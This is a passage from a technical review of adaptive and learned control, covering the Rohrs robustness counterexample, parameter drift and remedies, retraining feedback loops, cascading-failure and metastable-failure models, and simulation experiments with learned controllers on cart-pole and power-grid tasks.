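Real plants violate these conditions because every actuator and sensor has some fast dynamics that the model omits. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues studied how the proven algorithms behave on such plants in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982). A 1983 report by Rohrs and colleagues corrected errors in the first simulations. The final version is *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985).

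The designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), which takes about a second to respond. The real plant is

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor is well damped and responds in roughly a tenth of a second. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller computes its command from the measured output y and the set-point r:

u = k_y·y + k_r·r

Rohrs and colleagues simulated the loop with the two gains starting at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, where the loop is stable. The gains adapt by k_y′ = −y·e and k_r′ = −r·e.

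| Set-point | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | swings and gains grow, then the loop goes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then the loop goes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | output settles with an error for a long time, then the loop goes unstable |

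At 16.1 radians per second the plant lags by 180°, so a correction reinforces the swing it was meant to oppose. The error and the measured output then contain the same sine wave. Their product has a non-zero average, which the adaptation rule adds up over time, so the rule's effective gain at that frequency keeps growing. The first run became unstable while the gains were still well inside the linearised system's stable range. At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133°, and the second run stayed stable.

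The last two runs fail by *parameter drift*. In the final run the set-point is zero, so the error equals the measured output and the rule becomes k_y′ = −y². Since y² is never negative, k_y can only fall. If k_y were fixed, this plant would stay stable down to about −17, 26 times the starting value. That gain margin is unusually large, but k_y still drifts past the limit.

A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so the loop takes a hundred times as long to fail if that disturbance is ten times smaller. They also replaced the fast dynamics with less damped ones and reduced the disturbance to 0.1 sin 8t. The drift was slower, but the loop failed after about the same time because k_y only had to reach about −4.4 instead of −17. Low-pass filtering the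 output or the error is a common suggestion, but it did not remove the problem.

The plot of the fourth run covers 560 seconds and shows only the onset of instability. This controller would have passed an acceptance test that recorded the output for the first few minutes, but a record of k_y would have shown the drift.

### Two explanations of the failure

Rohrs and colleagues concluded in their 1982 abstract that none of the adaptive algorithms they considered could be used with confidence in a practical design. By 1985 they were willing to consider adaptive control where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability.

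In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but thought the argument about growing gain missed part of the problem. In his view, a constant set-point contains too little information to determine two parameters. With the set-point r and the output both at 2, the command is 2k_y + 2k_r. Lowering k_y by 1 and raising k_r by 1 leaves the command unchanged, so every pair of gains with the same sum holds the set-point equally well. A disturbance can therefore shift the gains, with their sum unchanged, until the fast dynamics make the loop unstable.

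Åström added that a large enough low-frequency sine wave in the set-point determines both parameters and prevents the drift. If the set-point can't be relied on to contain one, he suggested monitoring the signals and, when they are uninformative, either adding small perturbations or switching off the adaptation. He called this the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data."

In their paper, Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative signals help, but pointed out that the high-frequency inputs in their unstable runs also count as informative by the usual measure. The signals must vary at low frequencies and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbances. Even then, the loop may tolerate only an extremely small model error.

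I think Åström explains the cause better, but his explanation does little to reassure someone running a building or a power station. Buildings and power stations spend most of their time at constant set-points with persistent disturbances, as in the last two runs.

In a later review, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) calls practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted. His list of failures includes the MIT rule and the Rohrs counterexample, which he describes as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms. He also identifies a more general problem, that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. For example, a model that ignores the small difference between P₁ and P₂ in the first section works at a feedback gain of 0.2 and fails at 1. As an adaptive controller adjusts itself, it can leave the range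 where its own model is good enough.

### Persistent excitation and bursting

The formal name for informative signals is *persistent excitation*. Let φ(t) be the list of signals that multiply the adjustable parameters, which is (y, r) in the Rohrs example. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a time T and a number μ > 0 such that, for every t,

∫ₜ^(t+T) φφᵀ dτ ≥ μI

The condition requires the signals to vary enough within every window of length T to reveal an error in any combination of the parameters. If y and r are both constant at 2, the condition fails because the integral is zero in the direction that lowers k_y and raises k_r.

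Good control removes the variation that an adaptive controller needs to learn the plant's parameters, because a well-regulated plant stays near its set-point and produces almost the same reading all day. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves for one adaptive scheme that, without any excitation condition, the plant's state still converges to zero exponentially, while the part of the parameter error that the signals do not excite stays unchanged. The scheme can therefore control the plant very well with wrong parameter estimates.

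Wrong parameters are harmless until conditions change or a disturbance pushes them further off. The result can be *bursting*, in which a plant runs steadily for a long time and then suddenly oscillates. During the steady period, the parameters drift without affecting the output until they reach the edge of stability and oscillations begin. The oscillations contain enough information for the adaptation rule to correct the parameters, and the plant settles. Once it settles, that information disappears and the drift starts again. A long period without oscillations is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive controller is safe.

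The direct remedy is to vary the commands on purpose. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes perturbing the system at the start so that the network's weights converge before normal control begins. This does not help if the plant changes a year later. Continuous probing would help, but it keeps disturbing the plant. Feldbaum called this trade-off *dual control* in 1960, because each command must both regulate the plant and provide information about it. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe finding the right mix of regulation and probing as a huge challenge and the field's grand goal.

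### Remedies and what they cost

Other remedies accept that the data will sometimes be poor and limit the damage that adaptation can do.

A *dead zone* stops adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold. Disturbances cannot drive the drift if the threshold is larger than any error they can cause alone, so the designer needs a reliable bound on them. The drift can continue if the threshold is too low, but setting it too high leaves real errors uncorrected.

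*Leakage*, also called σ-modification, pulls the parameters back towards a nominal value. In the one-state example, the rule becomes θ′ = γx² − σθ. Consider an unstable plant with a = 1, γ = 1 and σ = 0.01. Without leakage, x goes to zero. With leakage, θ decays until γx² is large enough to balance the leakage, and the system settles at x = 0.1, a permanent error even when there is no disturbance. Leakage does not reliably prevent bursting either. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites a paper devoted to bursting in systems with σ-modification.

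*Parameter projection* keeps each parameter inside fixed limits. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that this keeps a one-state plant bounded for any bounded set-point signal, for a class of fast dynamics that includes those of Rohrs. If the error becomes large, the adaptation rule pushes the gain to its limit within a finite time. The loop is stable at that limit, so the error falls again. The gain may then move away from the limit and the cycle can repeat, so the theorem allows repeated bursts of bounded size.

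To choose the limit, the designer must know a bound on the plant's parameter a. The limit must be high enough to control the worst plant within that bound and low enough to keep the loop stable despite the fast dynamics. With the fast dynamics from the Rohrs example, an input gain of 1 and a reference model of the same speed, both requirements can hold only if a lies within about ±6.6. To use projection, the designer therefore needs some knowledge of the dynamics the model leaves out.

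*Slow adaptation* means choosing a small γ so that the outer loop runs much slower than the inner one. Engineers do the same when one controller sends set-points to another. An adaptive controller tuned this way takes longer to respond to a fouled coil or a failed pump, and responding to such faults may be why it adapts. Slow adaptation also delays the drift without removing it. In the Rohrs example, halving γ would roughly double the time to failure.

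### Recent results on online learning

Recent theorems extend this work to nonlinear plants and neural networks. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) proves that one adaptive controller stabilises its plant from any starting state and any initial parameter estimate. Under a further condition, the estimates also converge to the true values. The theorem assumes that the model has the right form and only its parameters are unknown.

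*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows the model to be wrong, as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may fit the plant better, but it can also lower the threshold. The paper leaves the size of this effect to future research, so an engineer cannot yet use the theorem to choose a network size.

*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) combines leakage and projection in a learning rule for neural models and proves a bound on the parameter error. The bound includes the usual error that leakage introduces. According to the paper, without excitation no learning rule can locate the parameters more precisely than the limits projection imposes.

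Claims about large networks that learn continuously have weaker support. *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems* (2026) acknowledges that strict proofs of convergence normally cover only a limited number of variables. A related paper, *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026), argues that learning converges when adaptation is slow and the inputs vary enough to cover the whole parameter space. It also compares the learning process to sliding-mode control, a method that holds a system on a chosen surface, but this analogy does not remove the need for varied inputs. A network with a million weights would need inputs that vary in a million independent directions, which a plant held at its set-point will not provide.

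*Physical AI* (2026) points out that a good fit to data does not make up for a missing guarantee. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) says that learned performance and bounded parameters cannot replace a guarantee about how quickly the loop responds. For controllers based on reinforcement learning, Annaswamy and Fradkov found few attempts to prove stability, all of which relied on additional assumptions.

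### Retraining as a feedback loop

Many learned controllers keep a fixed rule for weeks and then retrain on recent records. This is also adaptation, with a much longer time step, because the old controller helped produce the data used to train the new one.

Suppose a utility forecasts peak demand and asks customers to cut their use when the forecast is high. Each extra megawatt in the forecast reduces actual demand by c megawatts. Only one forecast will match demand after customers respond to it. If the utility retrains each month to match last month's demand, the gap between its forecast and this matching forecast is multiplied by −c. With c = 0.5, a gap of 10 MW becomes −5, then 2.5, and shrinks towards zero. With c = 1.2, it becomes −12, then 14.4, and keeps growing. Moving the forecast only halfway towards the new data changes the multiplier from −1.2 to −0.1, so the gap shrinks. This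 is another example of slow adaptation producing stability, but it also makes the utility slower to follow real changes in demand.

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues studied such loops in general under the name *performative prediction*. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the 2020 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for retraining to converge to such a model with close to the smallest possible loss.

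*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reduces the problem of reaching performative stability to keeping *regret* low, where regret is how much worse a learner does than the best single model chosen in hindsight. The paper describes this reduction as unconditional. It also covers several learners at once and settings where past decisions have lasting effects.

These theorems are about models and data, though, so applying them to a cooling plant or a power grid is partly an analogy. Performative stability means that retraining no longer changes the model. The plant could still be unstable under that model, because a controller could be the best fit to data from a plant that it keeps oscillating.

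Retraining also suffers from poor excitation. In the previous section, records made under the rule u = −0.5x were consistent with two very different plants. A controller that retrains every month only on its own successful operation has the same problem each time, so the new data will not correct an error that the old data did not show.

### Several adaptive controllers on one plant

Controllers that are stable alone can become unstable together. In the MIT-rule example, suppose n controllers each supply part of the command, so that u = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)r, and all adapt to the same error. The total gain then changes n times as fast, and the stability condition becomes nγr² < 1. With γ = 0.4 and r = 1, one or two controllers are stable, but three are unstable, which testing each controller alone would not reveal.

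Adaptive controllers that work together can be stable as a group even when their individual parameters are wrong. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) studies several robots that move one object without a central controller, and proves that the object's tracking error goes to zero. But many combinations of individual forces produce the same total force, so a signal that would be enough for one robot alone to learn its parameters guarantees only that the group's average parameter error goes to zero.

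Two adaptive units serving one hall could reach a similar state, with one supplying 15 kW of cooling and the other 5 kW of heating. The hall would get the net 10 kW of cooling it needs, and its temperature record would look normal. If the cooling unit then tripped, the other would still be heating the hall.

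## Models of cascading failure in connected networks

Large networks share loads among hundreds of parts. To study how failures spread through them, researchers usually reduce each part to a simple rule, such as "disconnect when the load exceeds the limit", and follow what happens after the first part fails. Researchers using different rules have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of grid.

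### Spare capacity in parallel lines

Suppose ten identical power lines share a load equally. Each can carry 95 units, and a relay disconnects any line that carries more. When a line trips, the others take up its share.

When ten lines carry 80 units each, the total load is 800. If one line fails, the other nine carry 88.9 units each and hold. If two fail, the remaining eight must carry 100 each, so they also trip and the whole load is lost. At 70 units per line, the system survives two failures but not three.

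The last column below assumes that each line has a 1% chance of an outage on any given day, independently of the others.

| Load per line | After one loss | After two losses | After three losses | Chance of total collapse per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 100, collapse | 0.011% |
| 80 | 88.9 | 100, collapse | – | 0.43% |
| 90 | 100, collapse | – | – | 9.6% |

Going from 70 to 80 units delivers 14% more power over the same lines. It also makes collapse about 37 times as likely, increasing its frequency from roughly once every 24 years to roughly once every eight months.

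Both settings survive the loss of any one line, which is the usual standard. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues note in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017) that engineers design and operate power systems so that a single outage is very unlikely to start a cascade. An optimiser that only has to meet this standard will load each line to 85.5 units, where one loss puts the other nine exactly at their limit. If its training records contain only single outages, those records give no evidence that 70 units is safer than 85.

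### How power reroutes in a real grid

Lines in a real grid don't share load equally. Current follows Kirchhoff's and Ohm's laws, so when a line trips, its power moves to every parallel path at once, and the next overload can be far away. Korkali and colleagues point out that many successive outages in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart.

Many network models of cascading failure do not calculate physical flows. Some pass a failed node's load to its nearest neighbours, and purely topological models use only the map of connections. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) notes that topological models need much less data than flow models, and that the most accurate flow models are often too slow for large systems with many failure scenarios.

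Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how this shortcut affects estimates of vulnerability. Two earlier papers had used similar data but disagreed about whether attacks on busy or quiet substations do more damage. Hines and colleagues simulated approximate power flows in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and removed up to ten substations at a time. Removing the ten busiest caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten chosen at random and about 5% for the ten quietest.

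The correlation between blackout size and *connectivity loss*, a topological measure of how many generators each substation can no longer reach, was 0.48 across all the simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that reduced connectivity by less than 10% still caused very large blackouts. Connectivity loss reflected some general trends but was a poor predictor of blackout size in individual failures.

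### The branching model

The branching model leaves out the wiring altogether. Each failure causes λ further failures on average, each of those causes λ more, and so on. As long as λ is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

If each failure causes an average of λ further failures, a cascade that starts with one failure has an expected total of 1 + λ + λ² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1. The expected total is 2 failures at λ = 0.5, 10 at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1 the sum grows without limit, and above 1 a cascade may continue until no parts are left to fail. Thinner capacity margins raise λ because each failure overloads more of the remaining parts. An increase in λ adds more failures when λ is already close to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99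 adds 90.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for many independent rare events, then about half of all cascades at λ = 0.99 stop after one or two failures. A small number of very large cascades raise the average to 100.

A constant λ describes the ten lines only crudely, because when each carries 80 units, the first loss causes no others and the second causes eight. Dobson, Carreras and Newman, who pioneered these models for blackouts, also studied cascades in which the chance of failure depends on the load. They spread the extra load uniformly to keep that model solvable. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) drops this assumption, so a heavily loaded part can do more harm when it fails. The paper shows that a generalised branching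 process still describes the cascade in very large systems.

### Heavy-tailed blackouts

In 2012, Dobson used a branching process and utilities' own records to estimate how far line outages spread. The event sizes in such records have a *heavy tail*, meaning very large events are far more common than the small ones would suggest. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) groups line outages that happen close together in time and finds that the chance of losing n lines is roughly proportional to n^(−2.56).

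On that fit, about 76% of events involve a single line, and about one in 70 involves ten or more. If the chance of losing another line instead stayed the same after each loss, and 76% of events still stopped at one line, about one in 350,000 would involve ten or more. The far end of the fitted curve is less certain, because a fit of this kind extrapolates to cascades larger than any in the data. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) makes this point about its own fits and suggests an upper limit on size as a possible alternative.

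Blackout costs have an even heavier tail. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), the probability that a blackout exceeds a given cost is proportional to that cost to the power −0.75. Blackouts ten times as expensive are therefore only 5.6 times rarer, so the largest ones dominate the expected cost. If this pattern continued without limit, the average cost would be infinite. Real costs are finite, but a single blackout can still sharply raise the average of past costs, so the paper proposes averaging the logarithm of the cost instead.

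The cause of these tails is disputed. Carreras and colleagues conjecture that grids move towards λ = 1 on their own, where the branching model produces a power law. This might happen to the ten lines if growing demand uses up spare capacity until a large failure prompts the owners to add more. But *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the mechanism as unclear.

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation for the power law in blackout sizes. City sizes also follow a power law, and a failure that cuts off a large city affects many customers. The paper estimates exponents of 1.37 for US city sizes and 1.31 for the number of customers affected by blackouts, which agree within their margins of error. This explanation doesn't require the grid to be near a critical point, so the power law alone is weak evidence that it is.

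### Highly optimized tolerance

Another explanation is that good design produces the tail. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle study a forest planted on a grid, where a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer knows where sparks are likely and arranges empty cells as firebreaks so that as many trees as possible survive.

The best designs have small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. Trees can survive on more than 90% of the grid in these designs, far more than in a random forest. The designs also produce a power law of fire sizes, even when the pattern of sparks has no heavy tail. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the rule for patch size. In two dimensions, the best size is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the spark probability, so patches are 100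 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. The largest fires therefore start in areas where the designer expected very few sparks.

Carlson and Doyle call this state *highly optimized tolerance*. The system is robust to the hazards it was designed for but very sensitive to others. One tree planted in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next patch. If sparks begin to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest yields much less, but small changes hardly affect it.

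Carlson and Doyle suggest accepting a yield below the peak. Newman and colleagues calculate how much this reduces the average yield when the designer gives extra weight to large losses. On a 128 × 128 grid, it falls from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with strong risk aversion. In both cases, the chance of losing nearly the whole forest goes to zero. They conjecture that the same designs would tolerate faulty firebreaks and shifted sparks better, and warn that the reduction in yield could be larger in other models.

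The theory has problems as an explanation of real tails. Newman and colleagues find that the model's curve for the chance of exceeding a given fire size has a slope of −1.5, while the slope for real forest fires is about −0.5. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that the general version of the theory gets its power law by assuming other power laws. Carlson and Doyle say that their forest model does not realistically represent any specific system. It is useful here because it shows how a design tuned to past hazards can become more fragile as its average performance improves, much like the LQG controllers whose margins shrank as their scores rose.

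### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication networks for control, and communication networks need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues model this mutual dependence with two random networks, A and B. Every node in A depends on a node in B, and vice versa. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner also works.

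When some nodes in network A fail, their partners in network B fail too. This cuts other nodes off from B's main cluster, which disables more nodes in A, and the process continues until no more nodes fail. With an average of four links per node, a single random network keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but the coupled pair collapses after losing 39%. The coupled networks also fail much more suddenly. A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, while the pair's shared cluster still contains about 31% of the nodes just before it disappears.

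A few highly connected nodes, or hubs, make a single network more resistant to random failure, but coupling two networks reverses this effect. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node fails.

Taken literally, the model greatly overstates the fragility of power grids. Two coupled random networks need an average of at least 2.46 links per node to hold together, even before anything fails. The Polish grid that Korkali and colleagues study works with about 2.42. Real grids are not random networks, and losing a control link does not usually shut down a substation.

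*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load instead of dependence and reaches a more mixed conclusion. When a node's load exceeds its capacity, the node sheds load to its neighbours, some of which are in the other network. A few interconnections help because the other network absorbs excess load. Raising the proportion of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cuts the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%.

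Beyond a certain point, adding links between a network and its neighbour makes large cascades in that network more likely, because the links let in load from the neighbour and add capacity that can feed a larger failure. Cascades across the whole system also grow. An owner who adds links to protect one grid may therefore increase the risk to everyone. Two unequal grids cannot both have the number of links that suits them best.

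Korkali and colleagues study the case where the second network carries information that can stop a cascade. They simulate the Polish grid, with 2,383 substations, and a communication network with a similar layout. After random failures, a control centre collects measurements every simulated minute and calculates the smallest cut in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines. The centre can only reach substations that still have a working communication path.

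The study compares three kinds of coupling between the power grid and its communication network after 5% of the substations fail. In the Ideal case, communications keep working when the power fails. In the Intermediate case, the chance that a communication node fails equals the fraction of local demand already lost, as it might if backup batteries were limited. In the Vulnerable case, losing a communication node also shuts down the generation and demand at that substation. More coupling raises the chance that the grid still serves at least half the demand in the first two cases, but lowers it in the Vulnerable case. Under Buldyrev's rules, the same grid also performs worse with every added link.

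More links therefore help when they carry useful commands and failures rarely cross them. This favours cheap protections such as backup batteries for control equipment. Part of the benefit comes from assuming that the control centre solves an accurate model of the flows and that the grid carries out its commands, so the result is not evidence that a controller with a large model error would help as much.

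In this study, topological models ranked five network layouts by vulnerability in almost the same order as the power-flow model, with lattices and the real grid among the most vulnerable. But they gave the wrong sign for the effect of coupling in the two more realistic cases.

### Failures that outlast their cause

In the models so far, parts fail and stay failed, but a computing service can fail with every part still running. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the shock has passed.

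*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, so some requests time out and clients send them again. These retries double the load to 1,400, which is still too much when the capacity returns to 1,000. The paper attributes four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade to failures of this type. It studied 22 such incidents at 11 organisations, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports from the same data that retries helped sustain more than half of them.

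*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a service stays overloaded after a surge in requests ends. The simulated server handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. Clients retry up to three times, waiting nine seconds before each retry. The load rises to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds and then returns to normal, but 600 seconds later the queue is still full. With about 100 requests in the queue, each one waits about ten seconds, so many clients have already sent another copy by the time the server answers. Without retries, the same queue would empty in about 200 seconds. Temporarily limiting the load to 8 requests per second, 16% below normal, clears the queue quickly.

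Whether this system recovers depends on the size and length of the shock, which is not true of a linear loop with a fixed controller. A short test surge would therefore not reveal that a longer surge would disable the service.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to feedback loops among parts that would each stabilize in isolation, and argues that the usual focus on overload misses this cause. For example, it is sensible for a client to retry a lost request and for a server to answer every request, but together these behaviors can keep the service overloaded. Sometimes changing the order of work, such as answering original requests before retries, is enough to fix the problem.

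They also describe an incident at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept oscillating without the usual signs of overload. Several adaptive controllers acting on one plant can cause similar oscillations. Brooker (2021) comments that control engineers already knew about such problems and that the 2021 paper overstates its novelty.

Like the overloaded lines, metastable failures often come from improvements to normal operation. *Metastable failures in the wild* (2023), a blog post about the study by Huang and colleagues, says they arise naturally from optimising for the common case. Prediction of these failures is improving, at least for software. Alvaro and colleagues report that their models find and reproduce metastable effects in hours instead of weeks, and that three or fewer servers and queues are enough to reproduce many of the problems they see in industry.

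### What learning software could change

In *Universal Laws and Architectures and Their Fragilities*, Doyle (2022) wrote that AI had so far contributed little to catastrophes in systems such as energy and transport, but that this was "poised to change dramatically". The forecast appeared in a conference abstract, without supporting data. Bulusu lists machine-learned control without stability guarantees as one of four structural gaps in resilience research.

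None of the cascade models above includes a learned controller. Korkali and colleagues use a conventional optimiser, and the 2025 and 2026 models of metastable failure simulate retries and queues. The following effects are therefore hypotheses, and the arithmetic only shows how large they could be under the stated assumptions.

*Common errors* could undo much of the protection that spare capacity provides. Suppose copies of one learned controller manage all ten lines. Each line still has a 1% chance of an outage per day, but a tenth of that risk comes from an error that trips every line at once. At 70 units per line, collapse then happens about every two and a half years instead of every 24. Going from 80 units to 70 makes collapse only about four times rarer, compared with 37 times before. Testing one copy would not reveal the change, because each line is as reliable as before. Using different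 models at different sites might help, although models trained on the same records could still make the same errors.

Faster reactions could help or harm. Suppose ten lines carry 80 units each and two fail. The other eight must then carry 800 units, but their combined limit is 760. If a controller sheds 40 units of load before relays disconnect the overloaded lines, it saves the other 95%. But if ten copies of the controller all detect the shortfall and each sheds 40 units, they disconnect 400. Generation then exceeds demand, and the frequency may rise far enough for protective equipment to disconnect generators too. Bulusu notes that inconsistent clocks can already lead subsystems to make incompatible decisions, and faster software leaves less time to resolve the conflicts.

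Earlier detection and better isolation would lower λ. Suppose a learned monitor prevents one in ten of the failures that would otherwise follow. If λ was 0.9, it falls to 0.81, and the expected total falls from 10 failures to about 5. If λ was 0.99, the same monitor reduces the expected total from 100 to about 9, so monitoring is most valuable on a network where λ is already close to 1.

*Thinner margins* could then cancel the benefit. An owner who sees fewer cascades may load the lines more heavily until λ is back at 0.9. The network would then carry more power with the same expected number of failures. But the monitor would still prevent one failure in ten, so without it λ would be 1. If a line tripped while the monitor was down, the expected size of the cascade in the branching model would be unbounded.

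## Experiments with learned controllers in simulators and laboratories

Experiments can test what the theorems and cascade models leave out. Researchers connect a learned controller to a nonlinear plant, usually simulated, and repeat the same fault with different controllers.

### A pole that is hard to see

In the *cart-pole* problem, a controller moves a cart along a track to keep a pole upright. Leong and Doyle used stick balancing, the human version of this problem, to explain how instability, delay and noise affect control (*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, 2016). Xu, Lee and colleagues then tested whether robust control theory's measures of difficulty also predict how well a controller learns and how much practice it needs (*How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, 2021).

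Their simulated pole is 1 m long, and a camera watches it from the front. They hid the top of the pole, so the controller had to work from the highest visible point. Any point below the tip gives the plant an inverse response, which gets harder to handle as the point moves down. A theorem then sets a minimum on how much the loop must amplify sensor noise at its worst frequency:

amplification ≥ (pq − 1)/(q − p)

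Here p is the factor by which a small tilt grows in each 0.02-second step, about 1.07 for this pole, and q is a similar factor for the inverse response. Lowering the visible point from 0.9 m to 0.7 m reduces q from 1.20 to 1.11 and raises the minimum amplification from 2.1 to 3.9.

Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of controller. One used reinforcement learning (RL) and trained for up to 10,000 runs. The other fitted a linear model to recorded motion and then used *H∞ design*, which minimises the worst-case effect of disturbances instead of the average. Both received either the exact position of the visible point or a measurement of it from a depth camera or a colour camera. The table gives the share of test runs in which the pole stayed up for ten seconds.

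| Highest visible point | Minimum noise amplification | RL: exact / depth / colour | H∞: exact / depth / colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 100% / 100% / 58% | 76% / 66% / 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 100% / 99% / 1% | 57% / 41% / 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 100% / 69% / 0% | 26% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The colour camera's error was 0.25% of the range of positions, against 0.03% for the depth camera. At 0.9 m, that difference cut the RL controller's success rate from 99% with the depth camera to 1% with the colour camera. At 0.7 m, the RL controller failed even with exact measurements, which have no sensor noise to amplify. That failure was probably due to the difficulty of finding a good controller there, or to the shortness of the track.

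The theory also predicted the order of difficulty in learning. The RL controller took longer to train as the visible point dropped and the images got noisier. But Xu and colleagues did not derive the amount of practice from the amplification figure, and their explanation, that only near-optimal controllers earn a useful reward on a hard plant, is a conjecture. (The 2026 lower bound of Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues later gave a proof of this kind for linear plants.)

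The H∞ method's performance levelled off after only a few hundred data points. More data did not help, because a linear model describes the pole well only when it is nearly upright. The controller balanced the pole from small tilts and failed almost at once from larger ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a slightly richer model could match the RL controller while using much less data, but they did not test this.

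### Learned controllers on simulated grids

A learned controller does much better than a conventional one in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks. In one task, the controller must keep voltages in a local distribution network between 94% and 106% of nominal. The learned controller uses PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the conventional one uses *droop control*, which adjusts each device in proportion to a local deviation.

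| Controller | Energy lost in the network | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 MWh | one per 5 steps |
| Droop | 2.86 MWh | one per 14 steps |
| PPO | 1.94 MWh | one per 3,000 steps |

These averages cover 250 test episodes with conditions like those in training, so they don't show how PPO would perform on a changed network. Part of the advantage also comes from intervening more, since the learned controllers curtailed and shifted roughly ten times as much energy as droop control did. Some customers or generators would have to accept that curtailment and shifting.

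In *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025) study controllers that damp oscillations across a standard 68-bus test grid when measurements from distant places arrive late because of communication delay. The usual method estimates the delay and compensates for it, which requires a very accurate estimate. Kwon and colleagues instead train a controller to improve its worst-case performance, and it beats the conventional compensators when their delay estimate is wrong. The compensators are weakest under those conditions, but such errors are realistic.

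In *Physically Consistent SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) for Microgrid Identification*, Du, Lai and colleagues (2026) take the form of the equations from the physics of power converters and estimate only the coefficients. This requires ten seconds of measurements, during which they apply small variations to the grid, between 0.1% and 1% of nominal. A conventional optimiser then uses the model to restore the frequency after large disturbances. On two simulated microgrids, this method outperformed a proportional–integral controller (the standard industrial type) and RL controllers on disturbances absent from the data. Du and colleagues also prove stability under stated conditions.

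The method depends on real converters following the assumed equations. A converter stops following them when it reaches one of its limits, so Du and colleagues discard measurements taken in that state before fitting the model. This is a sensible way to estimate coefficients, but converters are most likely to reach their limits during a serious disturbance.

Adding a second controller can cause problems even if each controller works alone, as in the MIT-rule example. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025) control energy storage with several independently trained agents. Together the agents can act too strongly and push voltages outside their limits, so Liu and colleagues add a step that coordinates the agents' actions during operation.

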